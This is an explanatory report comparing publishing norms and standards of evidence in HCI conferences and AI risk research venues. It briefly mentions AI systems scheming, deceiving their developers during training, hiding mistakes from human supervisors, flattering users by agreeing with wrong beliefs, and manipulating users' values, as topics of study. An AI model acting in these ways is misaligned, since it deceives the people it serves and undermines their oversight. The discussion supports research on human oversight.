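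From 2027, CSCW has no submission deadline for the conference. Authors first get a paper accepted by the journal, or by another ACM journal if the subject fits, and can then ask to present it at the next meeting. Presenting is optional. A paper that needs an extra round of revision may miss one year's meeting, but its authors can present it the next year without starting again.

### FAccT's origin and its mix of disciplines

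Fairness researchers in computing first organised through workshops. The workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) met in December 2014 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and later editions met alongside other computing events. A stand-alone conference, FAT*, followed in New York in February 2018. ACM began publishing its proceedings in 2019, and the conference took the name FAccT for its 2021 meeting.

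Having their own conference let fairness researchers publish archival papers, which count for more in a computer scientist's career than workshop papers, and recruit reviewers from outside computing. FAccT now asks authors to choose among six focus areas and uses their choices to find suitable reviewers. Of the 325 papers that FAccT (2026) accepted, 115 were mainly about evaluation and 78 about people's experiences and interactions, the area that includes HCI. Another 100 came from the three areas on law and policy, normative questions, and power. The remaining 32 were about building and deploying systems.

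Lawyers and social scientists often need to publish in journals, some of which reject work already published in conference proceedings. FAccT therefore offers a non-archival option, which puts only an abstract in the proceedings and lets authors submit the full paper elsewhere later. These submissions go through the same review as archival ones, unlike typical non-archival workshop papers. FAccT (2026) does not tell reviewers which option the authors chose. Most authors have still chosen archival publication.

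The move also had a drawback, because a separate conference mainly draws people already interested in its subject, while a workshop at NeurIPS could attract machine learning researchers who had come for something else. The loss was partial, since many ethics papers still appear at machine learning and language-processing conferences, as Roytburg and Miller's sample showed. It is hard to tell whether machine learning researchers would have taken more interest in fairness if the workshop had never become a conference, because their own field was growing quickly over the same years.

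Reviewing papers from many disciplines is difficult too. The program chairs of FAccT (2025) described keeping the process consistent across disciplines as a challenge that returns every year. The 2026 chairs received 985 papers and rejected 52 without review. They accepted 109 in the first round and allowed three and a half weeks for revisions to 304 others, of which they later accepted 216.

| | CHI 2026 | CSCW 2026 | FAccT 2026 |
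|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Submissions | 6,730 | 637 | 985 |
| Accepted | 1,705 | 194 | 325 |
| Acceptance rate | 25.3% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Deadline for papers | September 2025 | May 2025 | January 2026 |
| Final decisions | January 2026 | March–April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Months from deadline to decision | 4 | 10–11 | 3 |

The FAccT chairs found three months too short and recommended a longer schedule. For the 2027 conference, authors submitted by November 3, 2026 and will receive first decisions on December 22. They can revise until January 28 and will receive final decisions on March 23, three months before the meeting.

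### What reviewers reward

CHI's *Guide to Reviewing Papers* makes a strong contribution to HCI the main test. Reviewers assess originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, but what they look for depends on the type of contribution. CHI describes eight common types:

- new or improved interface techniques;
- findings about users;
- systems and tools;
- research methods;
- theory;
- visions of new kinds of interface;
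- arguments;
- validation and replication of earlier studies.

The nurse study would need to describe its interviewees, its method of analysis and what HCI researchers can learn from the interviews. A systems paper can rely on sound argument or experience of using the system, and does not necessarily need a user study. The list is not exhaustive. Wobbrock's *Seven Research Contributions in HCI* counts benchmarks and datasets as a separate type, which would suit some of the tests that AI risk researchers build.

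Authors also have to connect their work to earlier research. They must cite some scholarship related to HCI, though not necessarily CHI papers, and CHI tells them that a long list of references does not show engagement with it. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An AI risk researcher may find a real problem in how people supervise a model but present it as new because nobody in AI risk research has discussed it. Reviewers who know the literature on aircraft automation would probably object.

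Researchers must justify their methods, and reviewers are supposed to judge those methods by the standards of the relevant tradition. CHI expects experimenters to give enough detail for others to repeat the experiment, and interview researchers to explain how they chose participants and how their own assumptions may have shaped the findings. CSCW warns reviewers against calling an interview sample too small based on intuitions from other methods. HCI and more quantitative fields also disagree about sample size. FAccT (2026) tells reviewers not to complain that a method is too simple, and not to mark a paper down for using an older AI model when the paper's argument does not depend on the model.

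### A conceptual paper about a future system

A conceptual paper on a subject closer to AI risk research shows how these criteria apply. Its author argues that if an AI system could run a company's projects for months, managers would be unable to notice serious mistakes in time. She proposes principles for deciding which choices the system must refer to a person. She has no prototype and no users to study, because no such system exists.

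The subject is within CHI's scope because it concerns how people supervise a machine. She risks desk rejection if she cites only alignment papers and forum posts. The lack of data should not lead to rejection in the next screening, because the software's criteria accept an argument as support for a claim. But her claim that managers would miss mistakes is a prediction about human behaviour, so she would need to support it with studies of people in similar positions, such as pilots monitoring an autopilot.

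She could present the paper as a vision, a theory or an argument. A vision paper looks weakest, because CHI prefers proof-of-concept implementations to thought pieces. A theory paper would have to show that her principles help explain or predict something, or could improve a design. She might apply them to current coding agents and identify decisions that the agents should refer to a person but do not. An argument paper would need to interest a broad part of the CHI community and treat opposing views fairly. The theory route looks best if the coding example works.

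Finding suitable reviewers may be harder. The proposed descriptors include an option for work with no specific user group, so the absence of participants should not prevent a match. But the software recommends people who have submitted to CHI, few of whom may know the alignment literature. The associate chair can invite someone outside that pool. If the reviewers still want a user study, the paper will fail because the author cannot complete one in four weeks.

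CSCW would give her a clearer route. Its design and theory track, introduced for 2027, accepts papers without new data if they build on existing empirical research and well-documented cases. In the 2026 cycle, CSCW accepted about half of its 47 theory submissions, compared with 30% of submissions overall. The higher rate is encouraging, but the sample is small, and theorists who write about how people already work together may have an easier task than someone writing about a machine that does not exist.

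FAccT is the riskiest choice. Its call for papers excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing. It also welcomes foresight studies, sociotechnical approaches to AI safety and research on people's experiences with "envisioned" systems. The author would have a better chance if she began with managers who already oversee AI agents and treated the future system as an extension of their problems.

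CHI, CSCW and FAccT might all reject a conceptual paper on how a model could deceive its developers during training if it did not consider how people would detect or respond to the deception. Reviewers could reasonably call it out of scope, and adding extensive experiments would not change that. For much technical AI risk research, having to contribute something about people is therefore a bigger obstacle than having to collect data from them.

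### Protection of quality or a brake on new work

Supporters of this system can point out that many papers improved significantly in revision, according to the FAccT chairs, and that 71% of those sent back for revision in 2026 were eventually accepted. Authors also get criticism from reviewers who understand their method, at least when papers are matched well. CHI and CSCW both accept research that a committee of experimentalists might reject. In 2026, CSCW accepted 36% of qualitative papers and 26% of quantitative papers. These rates do not suggest a general bias against interviews and fieldwork, though they cannot show that the reviewers chose the best papers, because the submissions may have differed in quality.

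Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and HCI for *Everyone Else Does It*, a study of why researchers post preprints. Seven complained that peer review takes too long, and eleven that it is poor or too strict. One had a paper rejected after a minor revision, two years after the process began. Another said that quantitative researchers had reviewed her qualitative work and given no constructive feedback. A doctoral student working on AI and law said that reviewers from each field had told him to submit to the other. A fourth thought that reviewers tend to reject very novel or very broad papers.

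Conference organisers report some of the same problems with peer review as the fifteen people in a study of preprinting, who may be unusually dissatisfied with it. The FAccT chairs acknowledge that some reviews in 2026 were not detailed enough to be useful. CSCW's organisers say that some associate chairs stop responding without warning, each affecting about ten papers. The complaint that reviewing is slow applies most to CSCW. CHI and FAccT reach decisions in three to five months, but each accepts submissions only once a year, so a rejected author may have to wait for the next round or submit elsewhere.

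Critics also argue that the system favours research on existing products. A study of users needs something for them to use, and a product already on the market is often the easiest choice. By the time the nurse study appears in May 2027, the hospital may have replaced the system the nurses described. HCI researchers have long made this argument. CHI's reviewing guide recommends a 2008 paper by Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton, *Usability evaluation considered harmful (some of the time)*, which warned that testing an idea with users too early can kill it.

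CHI's criteria do not require a product, however. HCI researchers often test prototypes, and in "Wizard of Oz" studies a hidden person plays the part of a machine that doesn't exist yet. These methods allow research on future systems as long as participants can experience some version of them. They work much better for studying a future assistant than for studying a future loss of control over many AI systems at once. The criteria therefore favour things that people can try now. This bias is weaker than one towards commercial products, but it still leaves out much of what concerns AI risk researchers.

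### Preprints and anonymity

CHI allows authors to post a preprint before or during review, but warns that this makes anonymity harder to preserve. The submission must hide their names and institutions, and they must refer to their own earlier work in the third person. The associate chair handling the paper knows who they are, but the outside reviewers should not try to find out. CHI does not count workshop papers as prior publication either, so a researcher can post a paper on arXiv, discuss it at a non-archival workshop and still submit it to CHI.

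FAccT also allows preprints and hides the identities of authors and reviewers from each other. In its 2026 guidance, FAccT told reviewers not to reject a paper for overlooking work released in the four months before the deadline. This protects authors in a field where several groups may post similar results within weeks of each other.

Preprints weaken anonymity considerably. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which more than a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted searching online for papers they were reviewing. One of their own interviewees worried that preprints from famous universities attract more attention than those from less privileged groups. Others valued preprints because they reach readers sooner, and two said they post their CSCW papers early because CSCW review is so slow. One of those two was an HCI doctoral student whose most cited paper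 was a preprint of a workshop paper that had never appeared in any proceedings.

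## Publishing in AI risk research through workshops, preprints and forums

In AI risk research, a preprint is often the final version of a paper, while HCI researchers usually treat it as an early copy of a paper that will later go through conference review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that the newest safety research often appears in preprints and blog posts instead of going through peer review. AI risk researchers also use workshops, two linked web forums and the websites of AI companies. These outlets release most work faster than CHI or CSCW, with less review by independent experts.

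### Papers at machine learning conferences

Many alignment papers are peer reviewed and appear at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. Paul Christiano, who originated reinforcement learning from human feedback, and colleagues published an early version of the method at NeurIPS in 2017.

In Roytburg and Miller's sample, at least 1,525 of the 2,874 pure safety papers came from peer-reviewed conferences on AI, language processing or security rather than from FAccT or AIES. These figures are a rough guide to scale, and the number of AI risk papers in the narrow sense is smaller because the safety keywords are so broad.

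*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that AI safety still had no independent conference, although workshops and panels on it had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and the general AI conference AAAI. AI ethics also began with a workshop, FAT/ML in 2014, but had its own conference within four years. AI safety researchers continued to submit their work to reviewers whose main interest was usually another topic.

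The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new publication for the field, complain that machine learning conferences reward short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding and often have no place for research outside conventional computer science. Although they are promoting a rival venue, their complaint is plausible for theoretical work, since an argument about how a future system might deceive its trainers doesn't produce a benchmark score.

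### Workshops

Workshop organisers obtain a slot at a larger conference and then invite short papers on their subject. A few volunteers read each submission, mainly to check that it is relevant and sound enough to discuss. Authors usually get a decision within weeks and present their work as a poster or a short talk.

Workshops mostly give authors a chance to talk with people who work on the same problem. The Alignment Journal's organisers acknowledge that some workshops attract high-quality alignment research, but they find the filtering poor and the travel expensive, and note that a workshop paper is not a formal publication that helps a career. They also say workshop papers are of little use in explaining AI risk to the public, because public communication relies on peer-reviewed research.

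Both HCI and AI risk researchers hold workshops, but they have different options for publishing a workshop paper afterwards. An HCI researcher can develop the paper and submit it to CHI, where the reviewers know her field. An AI risk researcher has had to either submit it to a conference with much broader interests or leave it as a preprint.

### Preprints on arXiv

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subjects they cover. They check that a submission is a complete piece of research, presented with reasonable care and of interest to its discipline, but they do not review it as a journal would and give the author no feedback. A paper that raises no questions usually appears within a few days. Anyone can then read and cite it, and its date shows who had the result first.

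Once a paper is posted online, its recognition depends on readers. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the event. He said researchers have less reason to submit to a conference if their standing depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". This is true of machine learning in general, but AI risk researchers differ from others in the field in how often they stop at the preprint.

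On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris (2026) explained the reasons on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions had produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI tools, few people could write papers fast enough to cause problems for moderators, who dealt with those few individually. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

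arXiv's complaint is about quality as well as volume. As 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, it objects to "thin" papers of narrow scope and to "salami" papers, which slice one study into several. A rejected paper still uses up one of the month's two submissions, which gives authors a reason to combine small results.

The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not its other authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A team of four could in principle submit eight papers a month. Revisions are largely unaffected because arXiv limits replacements separately, to one a week after the fifth version. Few AI risk researchers write more than two papers a month, so most will never reach the limit. It could delay a supervisor who submits for a group of trainees finishing at the same time, or someone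 who uses AI agents to run many small experiments.

Avasthi (2026) opposes the limit with the second kind of researcher in mind. She argues that AI tools let a scientist go from a question to a result in days, but the volume of science on record now depends on how much time volunteers have. She acknowledges that these volunteers are under pressure from submissions to arXiv's main AI category, which grew more than sixfold in two years. Her objection will probably appeal to AI risk researchers who expect AI to do much of their research soon.

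The limit has not yet reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of about 2.8% over the previous two years. One month is too short to show what would have happened without the limit.

An earlier change may matter more to AI risk research. Since the autumn of 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required survey and position papers to pass peer review before they are submitted. According to The Decoder, arXiv never officially accepted these types of paper, but moderators had let some through at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are exempt. A conceptual paper about systems that do not exist yet can closely resemble a position paper.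 If a moderator classes it as one, its author must get it peer reviewed first or publish it elsewhere, most easily on a web forum.

arXiv has also raised the penalty for carelessness. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist. For a researcher whose main outlet is arXiv, a year's suspension would be a much heavier penalty than for one who publishes mainly at CHI.

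### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong has no referees. A post by an established user appears at once, and readers comment on it and vote it up or down. The votes add up to a score called "karma", which affects how prominently the site displays a post and indicates how readers have received its author's work. Authors can edit a post after publication, so a good objection may lead to a correction the same day.

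The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018 and still runs, is more selective than LessWrong. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, puts the number of members with full rights at 50 to 100. These members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. People usually qualify by writing many good posts on LessWrong that several members are enthusiastic about. Working on alignment professionally is not enough.

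Non-members can submit posts directly. Each post waits in a queue for up to three days, during which readers can see and discuss it on LessWrong. Their reactions help the administrators decide whether to accept it. If the administrators reject it, the author receives at least a sentence of explanation.

The queue dates from August 2021. Before then, outsiders could find the process opaque. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes how its writer, a doctoral student studying the inner workings of neural networks, applied twice in 2020 and received no answer. A co-author who was already a member knew a moderator and asked on the student's behalf. The moderator suggested posting on LessWrong first, and the two used the co-author's account.

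In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, a moderator admits that for a time nobody was actively paying attention to adding users. The moderator planned to read candidates' comments and judge whether they were the kind worth promoting, but found it hard to say what made a comment good. Academic reviewers also rely on judgement they cannot fully explain, but CHI publishes its criteria and gives every author a decision by a set date.

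A comment beneath the FAQ defends the high bar, arguing that researchers should be able to trust that everything on the forum will interest them, even if it misses some good work. In an early survey by the organisers, 34 users rated how much they wanted to see of eight types of content. New theoretical alignment research came first with 4.4 out of 5, and none of the eight types dealt specifically with how people use AI systems. The sample is small and dates from the forum's trial period, but it suggests that the founders had little HCI research in mind and that such research is among the good work the forum misses.

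### Release by AI companies

A researcher at an AI company can publish on the company's website without outside review, but needs the company's permission. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI began around 2022 to restrict what staff could publish, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts before release. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher also said claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

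These accounts are anonymous and concern a single company, so they are weak evidence of practice elsewhere. If they are accurate, the review selects partly for what suits the company, and outsiders cannot see what it removed. An HCI researcher in industry may need similar clearance, but a paper for CHI must also satisfy independent reviewers, unlike a post on the company's website. Such a post can still reach more readers than a conference paper, because it often includes information about models that nobody outside the company can study.

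### The community around the papers

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how the AI safety community sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning the researchers observed how a group works and talks. According to an announcement from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), Ahmed presented the study while it was still in progress, together with a second project on how alignment researchers work.

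The study covers four sites: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Online community-building includes web forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company and still reads safety papers posted on the forums in the evenings. In forecasting, people estimate when AI will reach certain abilities and what might follow. In prize competitions, a sponsor offers money for the best answers to a question.

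Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that dangerous systems are close makes a research problem look urgent, and a competition can then draw newcomers to it. The forums carry news of all this, and people also find many of the resulting papers there. An author's readers may therefore include potential employers and funders. CHI separates these roles more, at least formally, by hiding the author's name from outside reviewers.

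Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and did not examine similar ones, so their study cannot show that AI risk researchers are more inward-looking than HCI researchers. HCI researchers also have their own conferences and vocabulary and, as Chen found, increasingly cite one another.

Based on the study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code under which researchers would document their work, share their materials publicly and let outsiders verify their claims. Its summary stresses how much the community relies on trust and reputation. Such a code could make forum research easier to check without the delay of a conference, but only if researchers agreed to follow it.

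### Reasons for avoiding conferences

Researchers most readily cite speed as their reason for publishing this way. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained to Transformer that even fast conferences take three months, which he said was "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel that writing papers at all is a waste of the time left.

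Slow review justifies posting a preprint first, but it is a weak reason never to submit the paper. An author can post the preprint on the day of submission, and readers then have the result months before the reviewers decide. Hilton's point is stronger, because a conference paper takes extra work to write and revise, and posting it early does not reduce that work.

In 2023 David Krueger, the Montreal professor, listed on LessWrong the three reasons he tended to hear from safety researchers outside universities:

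- they already work with everyone they want to talk to;
- they do not know how to write machine learning papers;
- they are too busy with other things, and nobody wants to do it.

None of these reasons is an objection to peer review itself. The first would be a good one if the only purpose of publishing were to inform close colleagues, but publishing can also reach strangers who might find a mistake or already know the answer. The second is a gap in training that an experienced co-author could fill. Krueger based the list on conversations rather than a survey, so it does not show how common each reason is.

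Familiarity also saves effort. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that dealing with people he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Journals and conferences do some of this vetting for readers, but researchers may feel little need for it in a field small enough for most people to know each other.

### What critics say the field loses

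Publishing outside mainstream venues can lead researchers to duplicate existing work. Many AI risk researchers study mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to the subject do not engage with mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Reviewers at a language-processing conference would have a good chance of recognising an old method under a new name, but forum readers who learned the subject from the same introductory posts as the author would be less likely to notice.

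Critics also worry that readers who share an author's fears will be too easily convinced. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with ape language research from about fifty years ago. They argued that a small, overlapping set of authors who expect very powerful AI soon may be inclined to read hostile intentions into ambiguous behaviour. The group takes the risk seriously and wants better evidence for it.

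The third drawback of publishing on forums is low standing among academics. Krueger has written that some established researchers see LessWrong users as far more confident than their knowledge justifies, partly because the site has endorsed unsupported claims about how AI systems will reason. Careful work can suffer from the reputation of the posts around it. An HCI researcher who visits the site to read a study of human oversight may leave after coming across posts on transhumanism.

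Defenders can reply that formal review has serious problems too. It is unpaid and laborious, and so many overworked reviewers have passed the job to chatbots that ICML added a long statement condemning the practice. Forum discussions are free to read and often quick and detailed. The Alignment Journal's organisers add that traditional journals are slow and that their reviewers often know too little of the alignment literature to judge it well.

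These replies answer the charge that forum posts get too little criticism better than the charge that the criticism comes from too few kinds of people. They answer even the first charge only for some posts. The same organisers, who belong to the field and publish on its forums, call online feedback "extremely uneven" and say that only the most popular work can count on deep expert review. Their assessment carries weight because they have no wish to discredit the forums, although it also helps their case for a journal.

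Most of the interviews behind this debate come from an article in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports many of the organisations involved. The article criticises those organisations, so there is no obvious sign that the funding softened it, but it is journalism based on a few conversations. No study appears to have measured how often forum research duplicates earlier work, or whether its errors survive longer than those in conference papers.

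### New peer-reviewed venues

Some AI risk researchers have built their own peer-reviewed venues. ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series on mathematical approaches to alignment, produced reviewed proceedings and offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for turning the reviewers' discussion into a public summary. The total came to about $850 per paper. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI also holds a conference for both safety and ethics researchers.

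People from the same circle started the Alignment Journal. In 2026 it began inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford and researchers at alignment organisations outside universities. A philanthropic fund is paying for its first year. The journal is archival and requires a public preprint that names the authors, whereas CHI only permits one.

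The organisers want to combine the thoroughness of a journal with the speed of a forum. They plan to announce submissions publicly so that interested experts can volunteer to review them, and to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. Under one proposed scale, someone who returned a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600, made up of a $100 base, $400 for length and $100 for speed. One reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organisers admit that payment could create conflicts of interest or look odd to other academics.

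The journal requires a preprint before it will review a paper, but it exempts types of paper that the appropriate server does not accept. Without this exemption, position papers could be unable to meet the requirement, because arXiv now requires peer review before posting them. However, the journal says it will reject essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

The journal could bring AI risk researchers closer to mathematicians, statisticians and economists, whose subjects it welcomes, but it will do less for relations with HCI. Human-AI interaction is first on its list of topics that it is currently unlikely to review but may consider later. The list also includes the ethics and societal impacts of AI. The editors attribute the choice of topics partly to their own expertise. This is a reasonable limit for a new journal, but it means that the field's first dedicated journal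 will probably not publish research on how people supervise AI.

### One study by two routes

Suppose a team measures how many serious mistakes sixty programmers catch while supervising an AI agent that writes software. The team finishes the paper on September 10, 2026, the deadline for CHI 2027. The dates below assume that arXiv takes four days to post the preprint, that the team has an established LessWrong account and that CHI accepts the paper after revision.

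| Date | CHI | Preprint and forum |
|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2026 | Team submits the paper | Team submits the paper to arXiv |
| September 14 | | Preprint appears; team posts a summary on LessWrong and submits it to the Alignment Forum |
| September 17 | | Alignment Forum's decision is due |
| November 5 | Reviews arrive | Seven weeks of public comments |
| December 3 | Revised paper is due | |
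| December 17 | Final decision | |
| May 10–14, 2027 | Team presents the paper | |

The second route makes the paper public within four days, and the Alignment Forum decides on it three days later. At CHI, the decision comes fourteen weeks after submission and the conference eight months after submission. If CHI follows its usual calendar, a rejected team would have to wait until September 2027 to resubmit. By then the agent in the experiment would probably be obsolete, though the findings about the programmers might still hold.

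CHI's reviewers would probably ask how the team recruited the programmers and how the results relate to older research on people who monitor automated systems. Forum readers would be more likely to ask whether the programmers would do as well against an agent that deliberately hid its mistakes. The team could use the forum's comments when it revises the paper for CHI in November.

The team can submit to CHI and also post the paper on arXiv and the forum, because CHI accepts papers that are already on arXiv. Doing both uses one of the submitter's two arXiv submissions for September, and the forum summary takes perhaps a day to write. The preprint already makes it easier for reviewers to learn who wrote the paper, and the forum post adds to that risk. A reviewer who finds the post will also see other people's opinions of the paper. Posting only on the forum would spare the team the work of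 satisfying CHI's reviewers, but many HCI researchers may never hear of the study. Alignment researchers may not see a paper published only at CHI until the following May, if at all.

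## What each community accepts as evidence

To find out whether an AI assistant weakens its users' ability to weigh a claim or spot a mistake without its help, an HCI researcher would probably recruit some users and test or observe them. An AI risk researcher would be more likely to test the assistant itself, or to reason about what will happen as assistants become more capable. Each approach can answer only part of the question.

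### Experiments with users

A randomised controlled trial of an AI assistant gives it to people chosen at random and withholds it from the rest. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the likely cause. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such trials with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through twelve fraction problems. Everyone then worked on three more without help. Participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of these last problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

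A flaw in the design probably exaggerated this gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with the assistant could pass the problem requirement by copying its answers, so the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers screened people with a pretest taken without AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to a more believable 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

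Solving fractions is also quite different from exercising judgement. Shen and Tamkin (2026) came closer in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asking 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they did not know. Half of them had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors in it and understanding the ideas behind it. People need these skills to check AI-written code. The AI group scored 17% lower and was not significantly faster. Shen did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so experiments on users also take place outside HCI departments.

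*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tests judgement more directly. Participants have to make a civic decision using unfamiliar documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, so background knowledge can't affect the result much.

Trials can also let participants decide whether to use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomised the price of asking for help with logic puzzles, and people asked more often when the price was lower. Participants who never asked improved substantially between the first test and the last. But because they chose not to ask, their improvement may reflect ability or motivation as much as the lack of AI.

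Trials of AI have problems that drug trials mostly avoid. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running AI trials. Participants know when they are using an AI, so their expectations can affect the result, and members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot. Short, closely supervised sessions reduce this cheating but reveal little about lasting effects. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested people within about fifteen minutes. Someone who uses an assistant for five years might lose far more judgement, or might learn when to distrust it.

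### Interviews, fieldwork and records of use

A trial measures an average effect and often leaves its cause unclear. Shen and Tamkin therefore watched every participant's screen recording and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three, participants kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, the range was 24% to 39%. Only 26 people had the assistant, and they chose how to use it, so these figures cannot show that asking for explanations protects learning. The recordings do suggest a mechanism: the control group learned by running into errors and fixing them.

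Interviews can uncover causes that nobody thought to build into an experiment. A nurse might say she stopped questioning an AI assistant's advice because the ward was too busy. A researcher who spent a week on the ward could see whether she had stopped, and whether her colleagues caught its mistakes instead. Neither method would show how common the problem is or how well she would have judged without the assistant.

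People are also poor at assessing their own judgement. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* makes this objection to earlier surveys, including one in which frequent AI users reported weaker critical thinking. People whose judgement has declined may struggle to notice, and people who worry about AI may report a decline that never happened.

Chat logs record real use, so researchers don't have to rely on self-reports or artificial tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations for signs that an assistant could disempower its user. These signs appeared most often in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and very rarely in software development, which made up about 40% of use. But logs have no control group to show what users would have done without the assistant. For example, a person who lets an assistant decide whether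 to end a relationship might otherwise have left the decision to a friend.

Some researchers who study dangerous uses of AI have also come to favour description. They measure "uplift", the improvement in what people can do when they have AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run with volunteers. Afterwards, the team decided that formal hypothesis tests made little sense for such studies and recommended combining qualitative and quantitative data to learn how AI changes people's behaviour. Many HCI researchers would agree, though a regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release would still want some estimate of the effect's size.

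### Benchmarks and tests on models alone

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six behaviours that affect human agency. Language models write the users' messages and grade the assistants' replies. Anthropic's models supported human agency the most overall but were the worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Anyone can repeat the test when a new model comes out. A high score shows that an assistant behaves in ways the testers consider supportive, but not that its users keep better judgement, because no real users take part in the test.

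Researchers can also change one detail of a conversation with a model. For example, they might ask a factual question twice, adding the second time that the user believes a wrong answer. If the model then agrees with the user, the added sentence caused the change, and repeating the test a thousand times would cost little. Trials with people rarely isolate a cause so precisely. However, this test doesn't show whether users would believe the flattering answer.

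Bo and colleagues use explainable AI as an example of how this gap can mislead a field. Researchers built tools to show why a system had given a particular answer, assuming this would help people work with it. Later user experiments found that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system and make worse decisions.

### Mathematical argument and reasoning about future systems

Mathematics can show that a problem is possible before anyone has observed it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to maximise the expected value of r(x, y), the predicted human rating of answer y to prompt x. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, propose maximising a sum over a whole series of exchanges:

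r(x₁, h₁, a₁) + r(x₂, h₂, a₂; history) + … + r(x_T, h_T, a_T; history)

Here h is what the person does at each step, a is what the AI does, and the history is everything that happened before. The answer people like best now may lower the total later, for instance by making them rely too much on the assistant.

Suppose users prefer an assistant that answers at once to one that asks them to try first, and that both are wrong in 10 tasks out of 100. Users of the second assistant stay in practice and catch 8 of the 10 errors, while users of the first do not and catch 4. Users then miss 6 errors with the assistant they prefer and 2 with the other. The 8 and the 4 are invented, and only research on people could supply the real values.

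Arguments about future systems concern conditions that nobody can observe yet. For example, an assistant that is nearly always right gives its users few chances to practise catching mistakes. By the time it does work that is very hard to check, the people responsible for it may have lost the skills to supervise it, a worry that Shen and Tamkin also raise. Researchers can use an argument like this to identify a danger while there is still time to prevent it, and to decide what to measure in experiments. They cannot use it to estimate how likely the outcome is, because people might keep their skills through training or divide the checking among specialists.

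### Why AI risk researchers often work without participants

Models change faster than researchers can study their users. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, though it was nominally the same model. If this happens during a three-month trial, early and late participants in effect receive different treatments. Another expert pointed out that when reviewers ask about a newer model, researchers must recruit new participants, whereas they can simply rerun a benchmark. The AI assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study used GPT-4o, which was more than a year and a half old when they posted their results.

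How much this matters depends on what causes the effect. If people lose judgement because they stop practising, a better assistant is unlikely to help, so an old result may still hold. If the damage comes from believing the assistant's mistakes, a more accurate model could change the result completely. Developers could help by keeping a fixed version of a model available for the length of a study, as some of the experts suggested.

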